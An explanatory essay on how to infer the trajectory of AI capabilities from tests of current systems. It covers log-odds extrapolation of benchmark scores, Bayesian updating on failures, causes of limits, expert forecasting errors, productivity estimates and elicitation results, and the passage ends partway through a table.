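# Inferring the future capabilities of AI from evidence about current systems

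## Capability, level and trajectory

Forecasts of AI often start from what existing systems do. A mathematician gives a chatbot some research problems, or a radiologist compares a program's readings of X-rays with a colleague's, and draws a conclusion about the next five or ten years from the result. Such a conclusion combines a claim about how good AI is now with a claim about how fast it is improving, and the same person can have excellent evidence for the first and almost none for the second.

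### How developers build a model

Most of the systems discussed here are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they feed the network an enormous quantity of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network predicts that material wrongly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad information but is not specialised for any particular task.

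Post-training then changes the weights again. One important form is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so the model can practise on a huge number of problems without a person marking its work.

Developers can also get better results without changing the weights. They can give the model tools (a web browser, a memory, somewhere to run code) and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. They can also use more computing time on each question, so that the model generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning models are trained to work this way.

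For most of the past decade, gains in AI capability came largely from bigger training runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have come increasingly from post-training and from computing time spent while the model is in use. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its progress over 18 months came from further training alone.

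Ordinary use does not change a model's weights; a prompt or a correction affects the answers in that conversation. A junior radiologist who misses fractures in March may, with practice, catch them in October. But the weights of GPT-4 as OpenAI launched it in March 2023 would do exactly as well at algebra today as they did then. If AI has become better at algebra, that is because OpenAI and others trained different models. Developers do update models already in service, but they do it by training them further, which amounts to a series of small replacements. Replacements come quickly. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, doubted that learning on the job would help much even if it worked, given that the model "resets every two months".

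"AI in 2029" refers to systems that nobody has built yet. They will share some developers, much of their data, and conceivably even a base model with present systems. The errors of a present system are therefore some evidence about its successors, but the connection depends on how those successors are developed, and examining the present system reveals only a little about that.

### What one observation fixes

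Researchers cannot observe a capability directly. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) explains that they see only the outputs a system produces in particular contexts, and form an impression of what it can do from many such outputs. What a system can do also depends on the tools available to it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". For software, the closest equivalent to trying is running with a good set-up. A system's capability is therefore what it can do under the best available conditions of use, rather than what it did on one occasion. Finding this out requires elicitation, the work of getting a system to show what it can do.

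The level is how capable the best systems are at one date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks the level on each benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring different systems) as a running maximum, the highest score that any model had reached by each date. Someone who has only tried last year's free chatbot has at most a lower bound on the current level. The level also differs between tasks, sometimes widely, since the same model can pass a graduate science exam and fail at something elementary.

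The rate is how fast the level changes, on a stated scale. The trajectory is the path of the level over time across successive systems, including any changes in the rate.

While the rate is constant, the trajectory is a straight line:

level at time *t* = level now + rate × *t*

A test of today's best system shows the current level of capability but not the rate at which capability is changing, because a line of any slope can pass through a single point. Adding questions and marking more strictly reduces the uncertainty about the level but not about the rate. Estimating the rate requires measuring a different system, from a different date, on the same scale.

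### Two fields at 10%

The choice of scale makes a large difference. In an invented example, the best systems in chemistry and law each solve 10% of a hard test in their field, up from 5% in chemistry and 9.5% in law a year earlier.

Percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they have a floor and a ceiling, so it helps to convert them to log-odds, which have neither. The log-odds of a score are the natural logarithm of the share of successes divided by the share of failures. A score of 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes ln(1/9), or −2.20, and 90% becomes +2.20. In chemistry the score rose from −2.94 to −2.20 over the year, a step of about 0.75. Three more steps of that size would bring it to +0.04, or 51%. In law the score rose from −2.25 to −2.20, a step of less than 0.06, and three more of those would bring it to −2.03, or 12%.

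| Best score, if each rate holds | A year ago | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 5% | 10% | 19% | 33% | 51% |
| Law | 9.5% | 10% | 10.5% | 11% | 12% |

Someone who examines only the current systems finds two identical scores. Someone who also has last year's percentages might still underestimate future progress in chemistry, because a gain of five points a year suggests a score of 25% in three years, half the figure in the table. On the log-odds scale, chemistry's rise from 5% to 10% is the same size as its projected rises from 33% to 51% and, later, from 91% to 95%. Steady progress on that scale looks slow in percentages at first, then fast, then slow again.

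Real benchmarks have shown both the rapid rise and the stall. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) follows two of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, the best model scored 13.4% when the test came out in early 2025 and 44.7% by April 2026. That is a gain of about 1.65 in log-odds in little more than a year, much faster than in the imaginary chemists' field. On MMLU, an older and easier test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. The next two OpenAI models that Lee lists scored only slightly higher, at 88.7% and 90.2%. There was almost no room for improvement, since around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which makes an honest score much above 93% impossible.

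Why should steady progress look straight in log-odds? The usual justification is a formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used to put many benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that the score follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in *α*(*C* − *D*). Rearranged, that is:

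ln(score / (1 − score)) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

If *C* grows by the same amount each year, the log-odds of success on any one benchmark rise in a straight line. Across 179 models and 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that the *C* of the best models grew by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that growth multiplies the odds of success by about 1.7 every year.

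The scale has weaknesses. A score of zero has no log-odds, so there is no trend to extrapolate for a task that no system can do at all. Near the top of a test, the size of a gain depends heavily on the assumed maximum score. The MMLU gain from 86.4% to 90.2% is 0.37 in log-odds if the maximum is 100%, and 0.90 if it is 93%. The slope *α* also varies between benchmarks, so the chemistry test's larger step shows that its scores will rise sooner, but not necessarily that AI is improving faster at chemistry than at law. The formula also assumes that equal steps in log-odds are equal steps in ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the relationship between what researchers can measure, such as benchmark scores, and general intelligence as unclear.

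### Whether the rate holds

The 51% in the table assumes that the rate stays constant. The two chemistry scores cannot support that assumption, because any number of curves fit two points as well as a straight line does.

The rate of AI progress changes over time. Ho and colleagues checked what a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have predicted for the following year, and found the prediction slightly too low. They deliberately chose the least favorable date for the forecast, just before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

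More data points improve a forecast less than one might hope, because curves that fit past data similarly well can give very different predictions for the next year. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted several curves to measurements of the length of task that successive models could complete, which others had read as exponential growth. An S-shaped curve fitted best, and it predicted a plateau in the near future. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), on the day the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that were still on the exponential trend. Those releases contradicted the forecast of an imminent plateau, although one day's releases can't settle the shape of the curve.

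Support for a constant rate has to come from other evidence, chiefly knowledge of what drives the rate. It will probably fall if growth in computing power for training is about to slow, and it may rise if AI systems take over a good part of AI research. Ho and colleagues give both possibilities as reasons their own extrapolation could fail.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues against using extrapolation for tasks that present systems cannot do at all. He accepts it for tasks on which AI has some minimal competence. For other tasks, he would estimate the difficulty of automation from the resources the human brain needs, the training data available and the cost of telling the model whether it succeeded. His strongest evidence is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI systems could and could not do at the time, which omits question answering,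 image generation, programming and mathematics. Erdil's alternative is imprecise, however, because his calculation spreads the computing needed to discover the right algorithms evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over at least 15 orders of magnitude.

### Three kinds of expertise

People who make predictions about the future of AI have different kinds of expertise, and it is worth asking what each of them knows that is relevant to the rate of progress.

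A domain expert is a specialist in the task that the AI attempts, such as a mathematician or a radiologist. Domain experts are often the best judges of an AI's current level because they can tell a correct proof from a plausible one, or a useful reading of a scan from a lucky one. Their expertise is informative about the rate of improvement in fewer cases. A mathematician who has set the same problems to every major model for two years has measured a rate. One who can explain what separates the unsolved problems from the solved ones, such as greater length or the need for experience that nobody has written down, has information about what further training would have to supply. A mathematician who has spent one intensive month with one model has neither the measurement nor the explanation, even if they judge that model's level accurately.

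AI experts, who specialize in how AI systems are built and trained, may know how much computing power the next models will use, which training methods are new, and whether more training tends to remove a particular kind of failure. This knowledge bears directly on the rate of progress. But it isn't enough to make predictions about radiology, because an AI expert who has never worked in a hospital may mistake a high score on test images for the ability to do the job. Building AI also doesn't guarantee a good sense of how fast it is progressing. Erdil recalls that in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years, extended their answers in a straight line, and got an estimate of a century or longer.

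The remaining kind of expertise is in forecasting itself. Superforecasters, people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, have practice in estimating how often trends of a given kind continue and in stating probabilities that match how often things happen. This helps them judge whether the rate will hold. Forecasting skill doesn't include inside knowledge of proofs or training runs, so a superforecaster's estimate relies on the other experts' reports, including any mistakes in them.

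### What depends on the answer

A research group that expects AI to do a certain kind of analysis within two years has little reason to begin a five-year project to do it by hand. Career choices also depend on such expectations. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a keynote to a machine-learning conference, says that people who expect AI to replace everything they do within a few years may sensibly try to build wealth fast, while people who expect it to amplify their work should build skills.

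Some proposed safety rules explicitly refer to the rate of AI progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) considers a threshold that a model crosses if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. To apply it, a regulator needs a baseline from a fixed period. If the baseline were updated with the latest data, a steady acceleration would keep raising it, and the threshold might never be crossed. Larger decisions also depend on the trajectory. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants developers to pause work on better algorithms at the frontier until security and alignment catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano bases this position on a judgement that systems much better than humans at almost everything could arrive within a year.

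Governments that act too early risk adopting useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Past forecasts have erred in both directions, so they don't justify always acting early or always waiting. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a series of annual forecasts that each predicted growth in solar power would level off, but the growth continued. In the other direction, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic, but it had not happened across the industry, and Mowshowitz judged the prediction "clearly wrong".

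## What follows from knowing what a system can do today

A specialist who tests an AI system usually learns more than whether it passed. A lawyer who reads twenty contracts that a chatbot drafted may notice that it keeps losing track of definitions, so that a term means one thing in clause 2 and something else in clause 14. From there it is natural to predict that AI will not draft serious contracts for years. With X for the task and C for the cause of the failure, the reasoning goes like this:

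1. Today's system fails at X.
2. It fails because of C.
3. C will persist in later systems.
4. So later systems will fail at X.

The twenty contracts are good evidence that the system fails and some evidence about why. They provide almost no evidence about whether the cause will persist, because that depends on what developers do next.

### Where the argument is weak

The lawyer can be most confident about the failure itself. The main doubt about it is whether the chatbot would still have failed with better instructions, more computing time or a tool for searching the document.

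Naming the cause is harder, because several causes could produce the same mistake. The model may handle long documents badly, its training may have included few long contracts, or the chat program may have cut the document short before the model received it. Even researchers who can inspect the network have trouble finding the cause. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) described how neural networks learn shortcuts, meaning statistical associations that give right answers for the wrong reasons, and noted that nobody completely understood where the resulting errors came from. Researchers also disagreed about the remedy, and therefore about how long the errors would last. Some thought larger networks and more training data would be enough, and others thought something more fundamental was missing.

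Even if a limitation of current systems persists, later systems might do a task in a way that the limitation does not obstruct. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, gives the example of the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American secondary-school students take. Five years earlier, according to the essay, almost anyone would have said that a top result required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 then did very well with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge. Someone who correctly saw that earlier models reasoned poorly would have been wrong to predict that later models would fail the exam.

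Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on whether the cause of failure persists. Suppose the lawyer is 95% sure that the system really fails, 80% sure of the cause, and 50% sure that the cause will outlast the next two years. If the cause is enough on its own to prevent success, the probability of continued failure is at least 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.50, or 38%, since AI might also go on failing for some other reason. Another month of reading drafts might raise the 95% to 99%, which would raise the minimum to 40%. Complete certainty about the cause would raise it from 38% to 48%. If the lawyer instead found good reason to be 90% sure that the cause will persist, the minimum would rise to 68%.

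### How long different causes last

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that detailed knowledge of current AI can't settle what later AI will be like. Some limits, it points out, may be specific to one kind of model, while others may come from the nature of intelligence. For forecasts over a few years, it helps to distinguish more finely between limits caused by one model, by how developers train models, by the available data and by the task.

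If a system fails for a reason specific to one model, the failure can disappear with the next release. For example, the next release might include a calculator, or a chat program that doesn't cut documents short.

Weaknesses caused by a training method last longer, but they can end abruptly when the method is replaced. In the expert systems of the 1980s, people wrote down rules that captured a specialist's knowledge. The systems coped badly with new situations because, as Mitchell explains, the specialists relied on common sense that they used unconsciously and so never put into the rules. This explanation was sound for systems built on hand-written rules, but it did not apply to later systems that learn from data.

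*The AI Progress Paradox* observed in 2023 that language models were succeeding at tasks a qualified person could do in a single pass, without going back to revise, and did not expect more of the same scaling to change this. From late 2024, developers trained reasoning models, which are not confined to a single pass. The paper may well have been right about scaling alone, but it treated human-level AI as decades away, and a limit of one training method couldn't support a forecast that long.

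A shortage of data can be temporary in one field and persist in another, because it lasts until somebody collects the data or finds a substitute. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote, argues that where there is no good information about the right outcome, models will learn mainly from how people act, and so will not do better than people. Developers have got round this in mathematics and programming by having software check the answers. They have no such check in management, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good, and even then people disagree.

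Limits that come from the task itself are the most durable. In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, gives the example of curing cancer, which requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond. A better model might choose better experiments, but it could not produce ten-year survival results in two years. Mukunda also borrows Dario Amodei's example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

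People do mistake the limits of present methods for features of the task, and comparisons can help distinguish the two when a system fails. If another model of the same generation succeeds, the cause was in the model. If every model fails but a person succeeds with the same information, the cause probably lies in the training methods or the data. If people also fail for the same reason, the task itself is probably the cause. For example, if two conditions look identical on an X-ray and a radiologist needs a biopsy to tell them apart, any system that receives only the X-ray will also be unable to distinguish them.

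### How far one result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little a forecaster can learn from a failure alone. Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will be able to plan a certain difficult synthesis within two years. The chemist then tries the best current system, and it fails.

If AI is not going to manage the synthesis within two years, failure today is certain. If AI is going to manage it, failure today is still likely, because most of the progress may be yet to come. The chemist puts that probability at 0.9. The updated forecast is:

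(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.27 / 0.97 ≈ 28%

The failure lowered the forecast by two percentage points. Fifty more failures by the same model would not lower it further, because the calculation already treats the failure as certain.

Suppose instead that a new model succeeds at a precursor task, such as a shorter synthesis that defeated every earlier model. The chemist thinks this success had a probability of 0.6 if AI is going to manage the difficult synthesis within two years, and 0.2 if it is not. Then:

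(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 56%

Both results can be true of the same model. If they are independent given the eventual outcome, together they raise the forecast to about 54%. A chemist who reports only that AI still can't do the difficult synthesis is correct but omits nearly all the information that matters for the forecast.

Failures can be more informative than this. If the chemist had thought that a system on course to succeed within two years had a 50% chance of succeeding already, the failure would have lowered the forecast to 18%. A diagnosis of the failure can be more informative still. Suppose the chemist traces the failure to something in the task, and thinks the probability of such a finding is 10% if AI will succeed within two years and 50% if it won't. That would lower the forecast from 30% to 8%. The diagnosis changes the forecast this much because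 it contains information about what would have to change, which a count of errors doesn't.

### Forecasts tied to the methods of their day

Erdil complains that many forecasts, especially those by economists, treat future AI as present AI with lower costs and higher quality. He says that forecasters who try to allow for new abilities still tend to imagine AI spreading gradually to tasks close to the ones it can already do.

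One of Erdil's examples is an influential 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne on which jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that a computer can do a task only if a programmer can write rules for every contingency, so computers would do best where success is easy to define and measure. Over the following decade, deep learning (the training of large neural networks) produced systems that do many things nobody could have written rules for. Frey and Osborne's conclusion has held up better than their reasoning, since mathematics and programming, where AI is now very strong, do have clear measures of success. Erdil accepts that clear specifications still matter, but he says this is because they make reinforcement learning easier.

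His other historical example is the idea of AI systems as "prediction machines", from a book of that name by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. Between 2012 and 2019 the most prominent systems learned from labelled examples to predict the label of a new one, and the book described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Erdil thinks this led people to expect better versions of the same systems and to miss the arrival of generative AI. The description still fits language models, which begin their training by predicting text. But few people would have guessed from the word "prediction" that such a system could write a working program, so knowing how the systems worked did little to help people foresee what they could do. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, still draws on the book, but for the point that people always choose the objective for which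 a system is trained, which is true whatever the system can do.

These examples, like the 2016 table that left out programming and mathematics, show that the absence of an ability today is weak evidence that it will stay absent. They don't show which missing abilities will arrive, or when. Erdil also picked cases in which people expected too little, and the history of AI has plenty in which they expected too much.

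### The arithmetic behind a small economic forecast

Erdil's main contemporary target is Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of what AI will do for the American economy. It concerns total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs. About 20% of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI, and automation would be profitable for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. On these, AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour accounts for 53.5% of value added. Multiplying the four numbers gives the gain over ten years:

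0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%

(Erdil's version rounds the labour saving to 30% and the labour share to 50%, so total costs fall by 15%. He converts that to a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%, and multiplies by 4.6% to get 0.8%.)

The 20% comes from a 2023 study of which tasks large language models could affect, and the 23% from a study of computer vision. Erdil calls the result reasonable for a technology that is like the language models of the time but better. He objects that in ten years AI will be able to do many tasks outside the 20%, and that most of the economic gains will come from those tasks.

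Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a result ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

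Only the exposed share directly describes what AI can do. Raising that share alone from 20% to 60% would increase Acemoglu's estimate to 2.0%. The rest of the gap comes from assumptions about profitability and savings. Better AI would probably improve those too, but they also depend on wages, the cost of installing the systems and how firms organise their work. A 2026 paper by Anton Korinek and colleagues uses a similar formula for three scenarios and gets gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over only six years.

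Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that Acemoglu has kept to his forecast, although he calls it "no more than a guesstimate". He tells general audiences that AI will take over about 5% of work within ten years and add about 1.5% to GDP. According to Inc. Russia, he grants that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. He thinks the forecast is holding anyway, because few applications are both easy to adopt and able to change how firms produce things. He cites the precedent of electricity, which only half of factories and homes used in the 1920s, although central power stations had opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. He also draws on his own experience with speech-recognition software, which he has relied on since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. A recent version is advertised as 99% accurate, but he still has to reread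 every letter because the remaining 1% can change the meaning of a sentence.

Official data have not contradicted Acemoglu so far. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find that AI's effect on total US productivity appears small, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, by contrast, believes that firms are beginning to benefit from earlier investment in AI. He puts US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that spending on data centres could account for much of the economic growth he cites. Brynjolfsson also argues that major technologies tend to depress measured productivity at first,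 while firms reorganise. If so, two years of weak figures are consistent with both Acemoglu's view and that of his critics.

One can accept much of Erdil's view of capability and still expect only moderate growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. Their baseline of 4–5% a year is much higher than Acemoglu expects. Slow growth in the 2030s would therefore not prove that AI had remained unable to do most tasks, and forecasters should not infer future capability from a GDP forecast.

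### When hard means hard for the expert

In 2017, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related criticism of people who build AI. He observed that when the heads of research laboratories wrote that human-level AI was decades away, they usually gave the same few reasons: they did not know how to build it with present tools, their current work was extremely hard, and they saw every day how little common sense their systems had.

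Yudkowsky replied that the work would feel this hard at almost any distance from the goal. Companies pay frontier researchers to do what is difficult with current tools. Once better tools make a problem easy, a graduate student can solve it in a week, and the frontier researcher has moved on to something else. He asked on Twitter how many years earlier the whole field could have done no more with neural networks than one such student could now do in a week. The most common answer was five. The poll was informal, but the argument does not need an exact number. In terms of the chemist's calculation, a researcher's sense of difficulty is about equally probable whether success is two or twenty years away, so it should barely change the forecast.

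This argument removes a reason to expect slow progress but gives no reason to expect fast progress. Yudkowsky accepted that, and thought people would still be unable to tell how many more insights they needed. Some reports of difficulty are measurements rather than feelings, such as an engineer's report of how much more work each of the last five improvements took.

Domain experts can also misjudge what will be difficult for AI, because tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Mitchell traces this observation to the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec. People know that Go is hard, but they see, walk and hold conversations without noticing how complicated these activities are. When DeepMind researchers described Go as one of the most challenging domains, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades would be much harder for a machine. A mathematician's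 sense of which theorems are deeper comes from a career of watching people struggle with them, so it may be a poor guide to which ones will be harder for AI.

### The first-step fallacy

Experts who are impressed by a system can make the opposite mistake. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called it the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. As Mitchell recounts, it is the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards real intelligence since it began, so any improvement counts as progress towards that goal. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

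In 1959 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", presented a plan for programs with common sense. Bar-Hillel responded that the gap between the plan and even McCarthy's simple worked example was enormous, and that he was not convinced anyone had yet taken the first step across it (reproduced in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)*, 2012). Dreyfus later saw a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" across the field (quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, 2018).

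Early success often misleads people, partly because of a selection effect. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence an impressive task requires, so the first such tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the same 2017 essay. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned mainly that chess could be played at that level by methods with few other uses, and only a little about progress in AI. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, more seriously as a sign of progress because its methods looked more general.

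This affects the 0.2 in the chemist's calculation, which is the probability of the precursor success if the difficult synthesis is out of reach. If the new model planned the shorter synthesis by looking up similar ones, and nobody has recorded anything like the longer one, that probability might be 0.5. The forecast would then rise only from 30% to 34%. If it were 0.6, the same as if the difficult synthesis were within reach, the forecast would not change. Someone who calls the success a first step is assuming that this probability is low, usually without having thought about it.

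Developers may also be unable to tell at the start how much work remains. *The AI Progress Paradox* describes how self-driving cars had covered millions of miles without a driver by 2023 but were still not ready for general use, 16 years after a promising competition. Until a car can stay in its lane, its developers can't learn how it copes with debris, and until it copes with debris, it won't travel far enough to encounter many fire engines. The author knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets to confuse them. Each success revealed more of the problem, so estimates of the remaining work grew even as the cars improved.

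Success in a field with quick feedback may also be weak evidence about slower fields. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, three years after the company had described its models as good only at grade-school mathematics. Mukunda, in The Korea Times, accepts that progress in mathematics has been rapid but doubts that this will extend much further, since AI was applied first to fields with fast, clear feedback. His argument is a stronger reason for caution about cancer than about a field like theoretical physics, where much of the work resembles mathematics.

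Critics who warn against treating early successes as first steps towards general AI have themselves inferred lasting limits from current failures. The abstract of *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a rebuttal by the AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968), picks out Dreyfus's claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. The speed of 1960s computers was clearly a temporary limit. In 2021 Mitchell listed three systems that people had hailed as steps towards general AI: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3. Deep Blue's methods led to little outside chess, but GPT-3's successors, built by extending the same broad approach, went on to write software and prove theorems. Some early successes do lead to further progress, and the way to identify them is to ask whether the method behind the success can produce others.

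### What benchmark gains leave open

Benchmarks make the first-step fallacy easier to commit, because their names suggest broader abilities than they test. Mitchell gives three examples, named after question answering, reading comprehension and language understanding. By 2021 the best systems had beaten the human scores on all three, and news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were better than people at reading. But the systems had beaten people only at a limited version of reading, in tests that often allowed shortcuts. Mitchell calls such names "wishful mnemonics", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott used in 1976 to criticize the habit of naming part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understands.

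Cognitive scientists object more generally that a higher test score is evidence of improvement only on that kind of question, unless someone shows that the improvement carries over. Psychologists who design a test for people are expected to show that its scores predict something outside the test, such as job performance. A bar exam works fairly well for people partly because those who can pass it can usually also hold a conversation with a client and remember what the client said last week. A language model may be able to pass the exam without having those other abilities, and its training data may have included the exam questions.

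Gains on one benchmark sometimes come with gains on others. Ho and colleagues fitted a single capability score to 38 benchmarks, and that score would be of little use if gains on different tests were unrelated. But benchmark tasks have to be easy to mark, so agreement among benchmarks can't show how AI is improving at work that nobody knows how to mark. Tasks that differ from the training material in some planned way, or results from actual use, would be better evidence.

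If a test's questions appeared in a system's training data, its score can't show whether the system has general ability, still less whether its successors will. The score is nearly as likely if the system lacks general ability as if it has it, so the forecast should stay where it was. People sometimes mistake this problem with the test for evidence that future systems will lack general ability.

### When a diagnosed limit supports a forecast

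A diagnosed limit can be strong evidence about the future if the specialist has tested the diagnosis. The lawyer who suspects that the chatbot loses definitions in long documents can put all the definitions next to the clauses that use them. If the errors disappear, the diagnosis was probably right, and a fairly simple program could work around the problem, which is a reason to expect it to go away soon. If the errors remain, the cause is something else, and the lawyer can no longer base a forecast on the diagnosis.

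The limit also has to block every practical way of doing the task, including ways that present systems don't use, and it has to last for the whole period of the forecast. A lawyer can't judge how long it will last without an AI expert, who would have to say what might remove the cause, whether anyone is working on it, and how long similar problems have lasted. "Models handle long documents badly" might support a forecast for the next few months, but a ten-year forecast would need much more evidence.

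Yudkowsky once tried a quick check of whether forecasters have thought about this. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. A specialist who knows of a lasting limit should find the question easy, because the limit rules out particular things by particular dates.

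No AI system will show by the end of 2028 that a cancer drug first given to patients in 2027 improves ten-year survival, because fewer than ten years will have passed since treatment began. This limit comes from the task itself, so a more capable system could not overcome it, and it will certainly last beyond the forecast period. But the prediction is very narrow, because it leaves open whether AI will have designed the drug, chosen the patients and correctly predicted the result.

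## Tests of a single system

A lawyer who moves a contract's definitions next to the clauses and runs the chatbot again is changing the test to find out why the system failed. Psychologists do much the same with infants and animals, which can't explain their mistakes. They separate competence (what a creature knows or can do) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that people who compare AI systems with humans should make the same distinction.

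Babies watching a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface, so they apparently expect things to fall. They may drop their favourite toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

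Capability in AI is close to what psychologists call competence. A model that passes a fair test can do the task, at least under those conditions, but one that fails may only have lacked time, clear instructions or a tool. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability. Luck also matters when there are few attempts. A model that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Failure becomes stronger evidence that a model can't do the task as testers remove the obstacles, as Nim's teachers did.

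Comparing a model with people also requires an accurate measure of human performance. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that critics tend to score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. A model's score of 80% on a set of medical images, for example, is hard to judge unless radiologists have been tested on the same images, with the same time limit and no patient history.

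### What more computing and more attempts add

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much elicitation can raise a model's score. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their main experiment used six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models had much larger budgets of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than evaluators usually allow, and could submit up to 999 answers in one run. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right, and five times without.

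| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain from larger budget | Average gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (software tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
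| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

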